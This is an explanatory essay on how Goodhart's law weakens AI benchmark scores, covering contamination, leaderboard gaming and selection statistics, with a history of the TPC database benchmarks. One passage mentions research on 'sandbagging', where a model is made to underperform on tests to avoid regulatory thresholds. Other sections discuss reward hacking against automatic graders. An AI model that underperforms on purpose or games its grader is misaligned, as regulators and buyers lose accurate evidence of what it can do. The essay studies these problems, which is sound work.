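# Goodhart's law and public AI benchmarks, with the history of the TPC database benchmarks

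## What a public benchmark measures and what Goodhart's law says about it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a procedure for running it and a rule for scoring, that people use to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as a fixed point for measuring elevations. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and buyers and regulators take them as evidence of what a model can do.

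Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. A benchmark score may track usefulness fairly well while little depends on the score, but less well once sales, funding and reputation depend on it.

### From one question to a leaderboard

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems for language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches a stored one. Here is an invented question of the same kind: "A baker sells 24 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many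 does the baker sell that day?" The stored answer would be 36.

Testing a model on this question requires a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on a benchmark. The harness adds instructions to the question, sends it to the model, and extracts an answer from the reply. The tester chooses whether to show the model a few worked examples first, whether to allow a calculator, and whether to accept the first answer or the most common one out of forty attempts. If the model reasons correctly but finishes with "three dozen rolls", software that searches the reply for digits finds no 36 and marks the answer wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured output format, such as the machine-readable notation JSON, and they warn that a model can lose points on the format alone. Small changes in the wording of a prompt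 can also change the result.

Under exact matching, each question earns one point or nothing, and the published score is the average over all questions. This is the most common scoring rule. In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks use it for at least some questions, and 40.7% use nothing else. Other designers give partial credit, pay people to rate the answers, or have a second language model judge them.

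A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score. It usually gives one number per model and omits most of the details of how that number was produced, so two neighbouring scores may come from different harnesses. Scores may also differ by chance. If a model can answer 90% of all questions of some kind and is tested on 1,000 of them drawn at random, its score will usually fall between 88% and 92%. A one-point lead over a rival may therefore be due only to which questions were drawn. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

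The percentages come from 29 expert reviewers, who read 445 articles from six leading research conferences, none later than 2024. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate (an average of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are therefore less precise than they look, and they exclude the newest tests, but a good deal of miscoding would not erase a gap as wide as 16% against 84%.

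### The proxy and the target quality

A company may want a model to check its invoices, and a researcher may want to know whether the model can reason. The quality they care about is the target quality, and a benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Psychologists, who have the same problem with personality tests, use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. AI researchers often don't check construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the capability were the same.

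A benchmark score can be a poor measure of the intended ability even before anyone has tried to raise it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

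Other gaps appear later, as developers work with the test. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the baker's question and its answer are on a web page that a developer collected for training, the model can answer 36 without adding anything up. Reusing old questions makes contamination more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review took at least some of their questions from older benchmarks.

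Overfitting is improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to new cases of the same kind, and it can happen even if the answers never leak. A team might try 200 variants of its prompt and training recipe, score each on the same 1,000 questions, and keep the best. Some of the gain will be real, but the rest will come from fitting those 1,000 questions and would disappear on a fresh set.

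A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Suppose five models score between 97% and 99%, and the answer key is wrong on about 2% of the questions. The order of the five then depends largely on those errors. All five may be excellent at the task, and their scores honestly obtained, but the ranking is of no use to someone choosing among them.

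### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began with an equation that stopped working. Around 1970, Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, estimated a demand-for-money function, which uses incomes and interest rates to predict how much money people and companies hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for sterling M3, a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit, since if the equation held, it would be able to limit money growth through interest rates alone.

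The controls ended in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper in which the law first appeared, describes the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart attributes this to the banks, which were now free to compete and offered such high rates on large deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Such deposits add to sterling M3 but give the central bank no information about spending. M1 stayed on its old path. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead, so the cause remained in dispute.

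Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. Money-demand equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He summed this up for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

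*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives that wording as the original. The economists Takeda and Ueda quote it too, but they cite page 116, which comes from a 1981 reprint. The conference paper had only twenty pages. Goodhart himself remembers it a little differently. In the 1997 version, the regularity "will collapse", without the "tend to", when a government "seeks to rely on" it. He calls the remark a "jocular footnote". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned entry on a central-banking blog that reads as Goodhart's own account, adds that the remark rested on "just some limited empirical observation". The 1975 sentence is therefore a hedged generalisation from a few years of monetary data, and treating it as a theorem would be a mistake.

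Goodhart's law is also about pressure, which people who quote it tend to forget. In 1986, the Chancellor set a target for sterling M3 so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, and The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that the statistic would therefore become "as good as gold" again. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard that no buyer or investor reads is fairly safe from gaming.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying social programmes. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant think that his law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's.

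Campbell's clearest case of a corrupted indicator comes from Texarkana, where private contractors who taught children behind in school were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that they had agreed only to raise scores on that test. To illustrate the second half of the law, Campbell described police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which, a sociologist suspected, he had not committed. This practice made the statistic inaccurate and the sentencing less just. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

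The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, restating Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accountability, who had written much the same a year earlier and credited Goodhart. In her next sentence, she adds that the more everyone expects a good examination result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another, which in benchmark terms is closer to saturation than to cheating.

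These differences matter when someone applies "Goodhart's law" to AI. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that a government uses for control. It can fail without any dishonesty, since the British banks wanted market share and had no interest in inflating sterling M3 for its own sake. Campbell wrote about an indicator that people use for decisions, where the damage comes from those who stand to gain or lose by the number. Strathern's wording, about a measure that becomes a target, covers both situations, but her claim that it "ceases" to be a good measure is more absolute than either man's evidence supports. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a short blog note, quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. For benchmarks, that seems right more often than not. AI developers know which tests count, and they pay to do well on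 them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. But money spent on a score may also buy real ability, and none of the three wordings helps us tell how much. Manheim and Garrabrant go somewhat further by separating four mechanisms, ranging from selection on noise to deliberate manipulation.

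### Three uses of a score

How much a weakened score matters depends on how it is used. Researchers use scores to track whether this year's models do better than last year's, and, as Bean and colleagues note, the results help determine which improvements count as useful and where research goes next. A test can be somewhat too easy or too hard for this purpose, as long as its difficulty stays the same from year to year. Contamination that grows every year would do real harm, because the rising scores would look just like progress.

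A buyer may use a benchmark to decide which products to consider at all. A company choosing among forty models might drop every one that scores below 80% on a programming test and ignore how the rest rank. The score then only has to separate plausible products from hopeless ones, which even a rather poor proxy can often do. Vendors are still under severe pressure to reach the cutoff, because the buyer won't consider a product that falls below it, however well it would have done on the buyer's own work.

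Regulators also set thresholds, and these can give developers a reason to score low. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamentally important in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act, a category some developers may want to avoid. The same review describes research on "sandbagging", in which developers can program a model to underperform on a test.

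The most demanding use of a benchmark score is choosing between the two or three products that have passed a buyer's first screening. A lead of a point or two is useful here only if it is larger than chance would produce, does not come from a more generous harness, and carries over to the buyer's own documents, customers or code. A benchmark with a fair amount of contamination might still screen out the weakest models but be useless for choosing between finalists. The buyer could instead run an own-workload test, a trial of the competing products on the buyer's own data and tasks, but this costs more and produces no public ranking.

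Database vendors competed on benchmarks that customers used to shortlist products long before AI companies did. These benchmarks came from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry consortium founded in 1988, which sets detailed rules for measuring how much work a complete database system does and at what price. Vendors had sales at stake in the results for decades.

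## Theory: how selection, optimisation and competition weaken a score

Manheim and Garrabrant called their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Any of them can raise a model's position on a leaderboard without making the model more useful. They differ in whether they require a deliberate effort to raise the score, and in how the score could be corrected.

### Four mechanisms

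Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Similarly, the top model in a table of forty is probably good, but probably also had a lucky draw of questions or a harness that suited it. Readers can correct for this by discounting its lead.

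In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves a system outside the range where the correlation was observed. Suppose that among general-purpose models scoring 40% to 70% on school mathematics problems, those with higher scores also write better spreadsheet formulas. A developer then trains a small model on a million similar problems, and it scores 97%. No earlier model resembled this one, so the old correlation gives little reason to expect it to write good formulas. *Embedded Agency* says this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour is sharp.

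Causal Goodhart arises when a third factor raises both the score and the quality, so raising the score in another way does not improve the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising language models against an imperfect automatic grader, illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader trained on them may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising against that grader produces longer answers that are no more informative.

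*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law as people gaming the proxy. The clearest example is a developer who deliberately adds the test questions to the training data. The contractors Campbell described in Texarkana did much the same when they taught schoolchildren the answers to test questions.

One model's lead can come partly from a lucky draw of questions, partly from a grader that scores long answers higher, and partly from a developer having the answer key. A longer test would reduce the part due to luck but not the other two.

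### What a top score implies about quality

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to put into numbers. Write

score = quality + error

where quality is what a model would score if the benchmark measured exactly what the buyer cares about. Error is everything else: luck, a flattering harness, leaked answers, a mismatch between the test and the buyer's work. Suppose for now that error averages zero and is independent of quality, and that both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The correlation r between score and quality then depends only on how much of the variation in scores comes from quality:

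r² = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

and the best estimate of a model's quality is

expected quality = average + r² × (score − average).

If r is 0.8, r² is 0.64. If the average model scores 60 and the leader scores 80, the leader's expected quality is 60 + 0.64 × 20, or 72.8. The remaining 7.2 points are, on average, error. The leader still has the highest expected quality, because expected quality rises with the score, but its expected advantage is about a third smaller than the gap in scores.

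A buyer might use the same benchmark as an admission test and keep only the top 10%. With score and quality both measured in standard deviations of the whole field, a score one unit higher goes with quality 0.8 units higher on average, and actual quality scatters around that estimate with a standard deviation of 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.8²). Discarding the other 90% changes neither figure, but it reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 0.41. Within the shortlist, differences in score therefore account for a standard deviation in quality of only 0.8 × 0.41, or 0.33, while the scatter is still 0.6. The total standard deviation of quality is 0.68 (the square root of 0.33² + 0.6²), so the correlation between score and quality is 0.33 divided by 0.68, or 0.48. The same calculation works for any cutoff.

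| Products kept, by score | Correlation of score and quality among them | Their average quality, in standard deviations above the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.33 | 2.69 |

This calculation assumes that nobody cheats. The benchmark works well for screening. A buyer who could see quality directly and kept the best tenth would get an average of 1.75, and a buyer who selects by score gets four-fifths of that. The benchmark works poorly for choosing between finalists. If a buyer picks two products at random from the whole field, the higher scorer is the better product about 80% of the time, but this falls to about 65% if both come from the top 10%.

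Selection can also happen before a developer publishes anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from visitors' votes. Suppose a team tests 27 variants of a model that are all equally good. Their scores differ only by chance, and the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. With a true level of 90% and 1,000 questions, as in the earlier example, one standard error is just under a percentage point, so the best of the 27 would score nearly 92%, and the team could truthfully report that score.

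The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries. The best of five variants scores about 1.2 standard errors too high, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. These figures assume independent errors, which is roughly right when each variant gets its own voters. On a fixed set of questions, near-identical variants mostly get the same items right and wrong, so their scores vary less and the best score is less inflated. If the variants differ in quality, a fraction r² of the winner's lead is real, as before, with r now measured among the variants.

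### When harder optimisation does harm

In the table, average quality keeps rising as the cutoff gets stricter, even while the correlation falls. This continued rise depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation, again with error independent of quality, and works out what happens among the top scorers as the selected fraction shrinks towards zero. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

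For example, if the cutoff is 95 points, a model of quality 90 needs an error of at least 5 to reach it, and a model of quality 70 needs at least 25. Most models of quality 70 fail. The important thing is how far above the cutoff the successful ones score.

If errors are normally distributed, a model that needed 25 points of luck usually passes the cutoff only narrowly, because an error of 30 is much rarer than one of 25. A model that needed 5 points tends to pass by more. Higher scores on the shortlist therefore still indicate higher quality, though less clearly as the cutoff rises.

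Exponential errors thin out more slowly, and the average overshoot is the same however much luck a model needed to reach the cutoff. If quality also has a ceiling, then above a certain cutoff a higher score gives no more information about quality. Stricter selection then neither raises nor lowers the average quality of the selected models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

Power-law errors have a much heavier tail, so the average distance by which a model overshoots the cutoff grows in proportion to the luck it needed to get there. Weak models that pass the cutoff therefore tend to land further beyond it than strong ones, and on the shortlist a higher score indicates lower quality. In what they call the strong Goodhart's law, the average quality of the selected models rises with the cutoff, peaks, and then falls back to the average of the whole field. A buyer who sets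 an extremely high cutoff ends up no better off than one who chooses at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for power-law errors, based on a case in which errors are small and quality has a ceiling. Under the rule, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the quality's. That fraction is about half if score and quality correlate at 0.9, and 14% if they correlate at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. When quality has a heavy tail too, selection has to be much stricter before it does harm. In one of their examples, the rule sets the limit at one in 256, but the harm appears only at around one in four million. If quality has the heavier tail, because a few products are vastly better than the rest, the correlation at the very top approaches 1.

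On an AI benchmark, errors from the random draw of questions are close to normal. Errors from contamination probably aren't, since most models would gain little from it and a few might gain thirty points. If two of 200 models are mediocre but score 99% because they were trained on the answers, and the best uncontaminated models score 96% and below, a buyer who keeps the top twenty gets eighteen strong models and two mediocre ones, while a buyer who keeps the top two gets only the mediocre ones. The theorems about unlimited errors do not apply literally, because no score can exceed 100%, but rare large errors have this effect on any scale.

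The assumption that error is independent of quality is also doubtful, since a developer with a weak model may have more reason to game the test. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, the correlation still falls to zero and quality still rises, as in the independent case. They call this combination benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly at low quality, and pushing up the score drives quality down to its minimum, well below the average of the field. In this example, a somewhat lighter error tail makes quality fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Predicting the effect on quality therefore requires knowing which products have the large errors, as well as the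 shape of the tail.

### Developers who respond to the scoring rule

The calculations so far have left out any reaction to the benchmark. Several papers from 2026 analyse what happens when developers know the scoring rule and act on it.

Many benchmarks combine smaller tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects, and its headline score is usually the average over all of them. Suppose a model trails the leader by 2 points on average, or 114 points in total across the 57 subjects, and scores 60% in each of its three weakest subjects. If its developer trains it on the questions from those three and raises each score to 100%, the model gains 120 points in total and takes first place.

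*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many subjects each model on a leaderboard would need to train on to come first. It treats subjects as voters and models as candidates, so training on a subject amounts to bribing a voter. It assumes, in the cheat's favour, that training on a subject yields a perfect score there and does not lower the model's scores elsewhere. Among 22 models on MMLU, the median model needed 16 subjects to come first by average score. It needed 44 or 45 if the leaderboard ranked by mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats in each subject, averaged over the subjects. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks by average score and 22 by mean win rate. Win rates are harder to rig because a model gets no more credit for beating a rival by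 a wide margin than by a narrow one.

However, developers whose models are already near the top are more likely to cheat than those with median models, because they have more to gain and less to do. With five subjects or fewer, three of the 22 MMLU models could hold first place under averaging, including the current leader, but only the leader could under mean win rate. This is a difference of two models in a very small table, so it deserves less weight than the medians. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of subjects under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software solved the problem exactly for both of their leaderboards.

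Mean win rate is the rule that best resists training on the test, but it has another weakness. People can manipulate it through the list of entrants, because a model's position depends on which other models are in the table. It gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains how someone who wants model A to beat model B can exploit such a rule by entering a third model, C, that voters place just below A. Voters who prefer A now rank the three A, C, B, so A's lead over B with them grows from one point to two. Voters who prefer B rank them B, A, C, so B's lead with them stays at one point. A therefore gains on B although no voter has changed their mind about the two.

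Entering copies of a model can help its producer even when the entrants have no such effect on one another. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model a strength and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assume that voters behave exactly as this formula predicts. The ranking would then be correct with unlimited votes, but with limited votes each copy of a model gets its own random error, which gives a producer who cares only about its best placing another chance at a high one. Ten equally good models from ten producers each have a 10% chance of coming first. If one producer enters ten copies of its model, it has ten of the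 nineteen entries and a 53% chance.

Hays and colleagues prove that submitting an extra copy benefits any model with a real but uncertain chance of first place, provided there are enough models and votes. They also simulated the effect, treating Arena's published strengths on 1 January 2026 as the true values. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, and they went to models with many others close to them in strength. Such close groupings are common on Arena, where the first-placed model beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons. The simulation shows what producers could gain from extra copies, but does not measure how many have submitted them.

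The proposed remedy is to make each producer rank its own models in advance. The organiser then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating of any model its producer ranked above it. Since the producer has to pick its winner before the votes come in, submitting a second copy gives it almost no advantage. If producers rank their models honestly and no two models are exactly equal, the leaderboard converges on the correct order as votes accumulate. But a producer with no hope of winning overall might rank its freely downloadable model above a slightly better closed one, to protect its chances on the leaderboard for downloadable models. In a second version of the remedy, the organiser ignores the producer's order wherever the votes clearly separate two models. With enough votes, that version ranks models correctly whatever the producers report.

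Developers can also raise a score by spending money on training aimed at a benchmark's format and subject. This practice, known in the field as benchmaxxing, need not involve leaked questions or break any rule. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats it as a game in which each model has a fixed quality, known to rival developers but not to the organiser. Developers may pay for training for the benchmark, and their rewards depend only on rank. The paper assumes that the better model scores higher after equal training, that further training brings diminishing gains, and that catching up with a better model does not get easier at higher scores.

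The first result is that if the game has a stable outcome, in which no developer would gain by changing its spending alone, then no developer spends anything on the benchmark and the leaderboard ranks by quality. The argument starts with the last-placed developer, which gains nothing from spending that leaves it last, so it stops. The developer above then keeps its place without spending, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the leader.

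However, this outcome is stable only if, at every rank, overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Suppose first place is worth £10 million more than second, and £1 million of extra training is enough to take it. The second-placed developer will pay, the displaced leader will then have a reason to respond, and spending will never reach a stable level. The leaderboard then shows only a temporary order, which may or may not match quality. Overtaking is cheapest where scores are close together, as they are on saturated tests and on very hard ones that every model fails.

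The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* states that current benchmarks have no stable outcome. The theorem is narrower, since it depends on rewards outweighing costs, and Chen and colleagues did not measure what a place on any real leaderboard is worth. They did estimate how much training would change the order of five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Using size as a stand-in for quality, they found that 18 extra training steps were enough. Their remedy, tune-before-test, has the organiser give every model the same amount of training on the task before scoring it. After 3,000 steps of this training for each model, changing the order would take another 384,668. That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the curves they measured, from one family of models, so it is better read as a rough magnitude than as an exact count. The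 remedy also uses the organiser's computing time and partly measures how well a model adapts, which is not always what a buyer wants to know.

In this game, spending on the benchmark improves only the score. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, consider the opposite case, in which developers invest in real capabilities such as coding or mathematics to win more comparisons. Developers who turn investment into ability in similar ways can end up with similar strengths. Lasting advantages in different fields can keep their strengths different, although the paper also gives an example of two very different developers whose models end up almost alike. Overall performance converges if returns diminish and lagging developers keep closing a fixed share of the gap.

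Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 broadly fit this pattern. Developers that were 10 points further behind the best rival in a category gained, on average, 4.8 points more with their next leading model. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53%. Some developers kept the same relative strengths throughout. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, and developers that were behind might well have caught up without one.

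As models converge in quality, noise makes up a larger part of the differences between their scores, which weakens the score even when every gain is real. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, the errors had three-quarters the spread of quality. If the spread of quality halves and the errors stay the same, the correlation across the whole field drops to 0.55.

### How large is the effect?

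These results don't show how many points real scores overstate quality by, because only the score in the equation score = quality + error can be observed. If a model's score rises from 80 to 86, the gain could be six points of quality, six points of error or any mixture. The correlation of 0.8 was also an assumption, and the correlation within the top 10% depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.95 across the whole field would fall to 0.78 within the top 10%, and a buyer could reasonably choose between finalists by score, while a correlation of 0.5 would fall to 0.23.

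The point at which further optimisation starts to do harm is just as hard to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple kind of optimisation, in which a model produces several answers and the one that an automatic grader scores highest is kept. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the number of answers grows. It may rise and then fall, rise throughout, or fall from the start. The paper's method for finding the turning point requires true quality scores for a sample of answers.

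*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimise it. That first claim is compatible with the work of Khalaf and colleagues, who find the point only by measuring what the proxy was supposed to replace. Maier and colleagues also think the harmful case is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. That goes beyond the mathematics, which allows harmless and helpful cases too. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

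A second test can help estimate r, the correlation between a score and the quality it is meant to measure. If two tests measure the same quality with equally large, independent errors, the correlation between their scores equals r². A correlation of 0.64 between an old benchmark and a freshly written version of it would imply that each correlates at 0.8 with the quality they share. But errors common to both tests, such as those caused by a multiple-choice format that suits some models, would count as quality in this calculation. A trial on a buyer's own work is less likely to share such errors with the benchmark.

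## Case history: transaction-processing benchmarks, 1985 to 1998

The database industry is a good case for trying to distinguish better products from greater skill at the benchmark, because for most of a decade vendors published their scores with their prices and methods.

Kim Shanley's *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) is the fullest account of those years. Shanley's public relations firm administered the TPC, which gave Shanley a reason to present the council's reforms as successes. Most of the other witnesses worked for companies that competed on the benchmarks, with the trade press the main exception.

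### TP1 and DebitCredit

In the early 1980s, businesses began to let clerks and customers update a central database directly, for instance at a cash machine. Older systems had collected entries and processed them later in a batch. Vendors of the new transaction-processing systems advertised speeds in transactions per second (tps), but they had no standard transaction, so buyers could not compare the figures.

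Many vendors based their claims on TP1, a test that IBM developed for internal use and that later entered the public domain. TP1 ran cash-machine transactions in batch mode. Shanley writes that the test left out the network and the people at terminals, so a system could reach speeds it would never reach with real users attached. Shanley adds that the test was poorly defined and that nobody supervised the vendors who ran it. Journalists and buyers came to distrust the results, and vendors complained that their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

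Jim Gray, a database researcher at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a stricter test called DebitCredit in *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985). The paper appeared under the name "Anon et al" and credited two dozen people from universities, vendors and user companies. Gray wrote nearly all of it, according to *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (DeWitt and Levine, 2008). The pseudonym protected the contributors who had supplied results from their employers' systems.

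The DebitCredit test came from a real purchase. In 1973, a large bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online and handle 100 transactions per second (tps) at peak times. One vendor bid $5 million and another $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 per tps. The bank chose the cheaper system. DebitCredit therefore reported price per tps alongside speed.

The price covered five years of hardware, software and maintenance. Shanley calls this the total system cost, but the 1985 paper acknowledges that it includes only what the vendor supplies for the machine room. The price excludes terminals, communication lines, programming and staff, and the paper estimates that the included items make up about a fifth of what a system costs its owner.

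The rules described what a system had to do, and vendors could use any machine or program that did it. Vendors had to enlarge the database in proportion to the speed they claimed. A claim of 100 tps required all 10 million accounts, and a claim of 10 tps required 1 million. Without this scaling rule, a vendor could have shrunk the database until it fitted in memory and avoided most of the slow disk reads. Gray later ran the test on a laptop at more than 8,000 tps, but, as DeWitt and Levine point out, he did not fully follow his own scaling rules. A full-sized database for that speed would have held over 800 million accounts.

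Finally, 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. This stopped vendors from raising the total by letting customers queue.

Even with these rules, the score was a rough proxy. The fastest system in the paper ran 400 tps at $40,000 per tps, but it had no transaction logging, and an expert would have needed six months to get DebitCredit working on it, compared with a day or two on some other systems. Most of the contributors had spent their careers building systems with many features, and they found it painful to publish a measure that rewarded simplicity. They also reported that typical customers paid three to five times as much per tps as the vendors' figures implied, and reached only small fractions of the vendors' speeds. They suspected that the vendors had tuned their systems perfectly, while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all. Gray later described the speed a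 salesperson quotes as an upper limit on the product's performance.

### How vendors dropped the rules

No organisation enforced the DebitCredit rules, and vendors often dropped the ones that slowed them down. A dispute between IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), reported in the trade publication Tech Monitor, shows how unreliable the published numbers were. DEC released externally audited tests in which two IBM machines ran at 5.0 and 7.3 transactions per second (tps). IBM hired its own consultant, who got 17.1 and 22.1 tps from the same two models. DEC objected that IBM had simulated ten terminals for each tps, whereas DEC had simulated a hundred. IBM repeated the test DEC's way and still got 15.8 and 20.8 tps.

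The number of terminals therefore accounted for very little of the roughly threefold difference. Neither company had published its full method, so outsiders could not tell what caused the rest. An IBM manager also said that databases of the required size were expensive to build and that vendors might not be fully following the scaling rules.

Independent testers could not settle such disputes because every major database vendor except IBM banned benchmarking in its licence agreements, so results had to come from the vendors themselves. DeWitt had helped to write an earlier academic benchmark that compared commercial databases, and the vendors had added the bans in response.

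Tandem had already shown how a vendor could make its own result more credible. In 1987 it announced a result of 208 transactions per second on DebitCredit. According to the TPC, Gray added an independent audit and a full disclosure report explaining how Tandem had obtained the result. Tom Sawyer, a consultant Tandem had called in to certify a record, wrote the audit procedures that the council later adopted, according to the TPC's page on him.

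Omri Serlin, an industry analyst who contributed to the 1985 paper, campaigned for common rules. On 10 August 1988 he persuaded eight companies to form the TPC, and for two years he was its chairman, treasurer and administrator. Within a year the TPC had 27 members, including IBM and DEC.

### How TPC-A worked

The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It kept DebitCredit's imaginary bank and specified the missing details that vendors had been exploiting. Under the final version of the rules (TPC, 1994), a vendor who hoped to report 100 tps would proceed as follows.

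1. The vendor builds a database with 1 branch, 10 tellers and 100,000 accounts for each tps, which here means 100 branches, 1,000 tellers and 10 million accounts.
2. A separate computer imitates ten terminals for each tps, or 1,000 in all. Each terminal sends a deposit or withdrawal, waits for the reply, and pauses before sending another. It may send no more than one every ten seconds on average.
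3. For each message, the system adds the amount to the account balance, writes a line in a history file, and updates the balances of the teller and the branch. It then commits the transaction, which makes all four changes permanent together, and sends the new account balance to the terminal. In about 15% of cases the account belongs to a different branch from the teller.
4. The measurement lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, after the system has settled into a steady speed. The system must be able to keep up that speed for eight hours, so a vendor cannot put off disk writes until the measurement is over.
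5. The score, in units called tpsA, is the number of completed transactions divided by the time in seconds. At least 90% of them must take less than two seconds, a looser limit than DebitCredit's.
6. The vendor divides the five-year price of the system, now including the terminals, by the score.

The vendor also had to show that the database kept its records correct. In one test, the vendor crashed the system under full load, restarted it, and checked that every transaction the terminals had recorded as complete was still in the history file. DeWitt and Levine write that these tests exposed countless bugs in crash recovery, even in mature products. Customers benefited from those repairs even if their own work did not resemble TPC-A.

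All of this went into a full disclosure report, which anyone could read. The report by Silicon Graphics (1994), for example, lists the network, the operating system, and the language and compiler of the test program.

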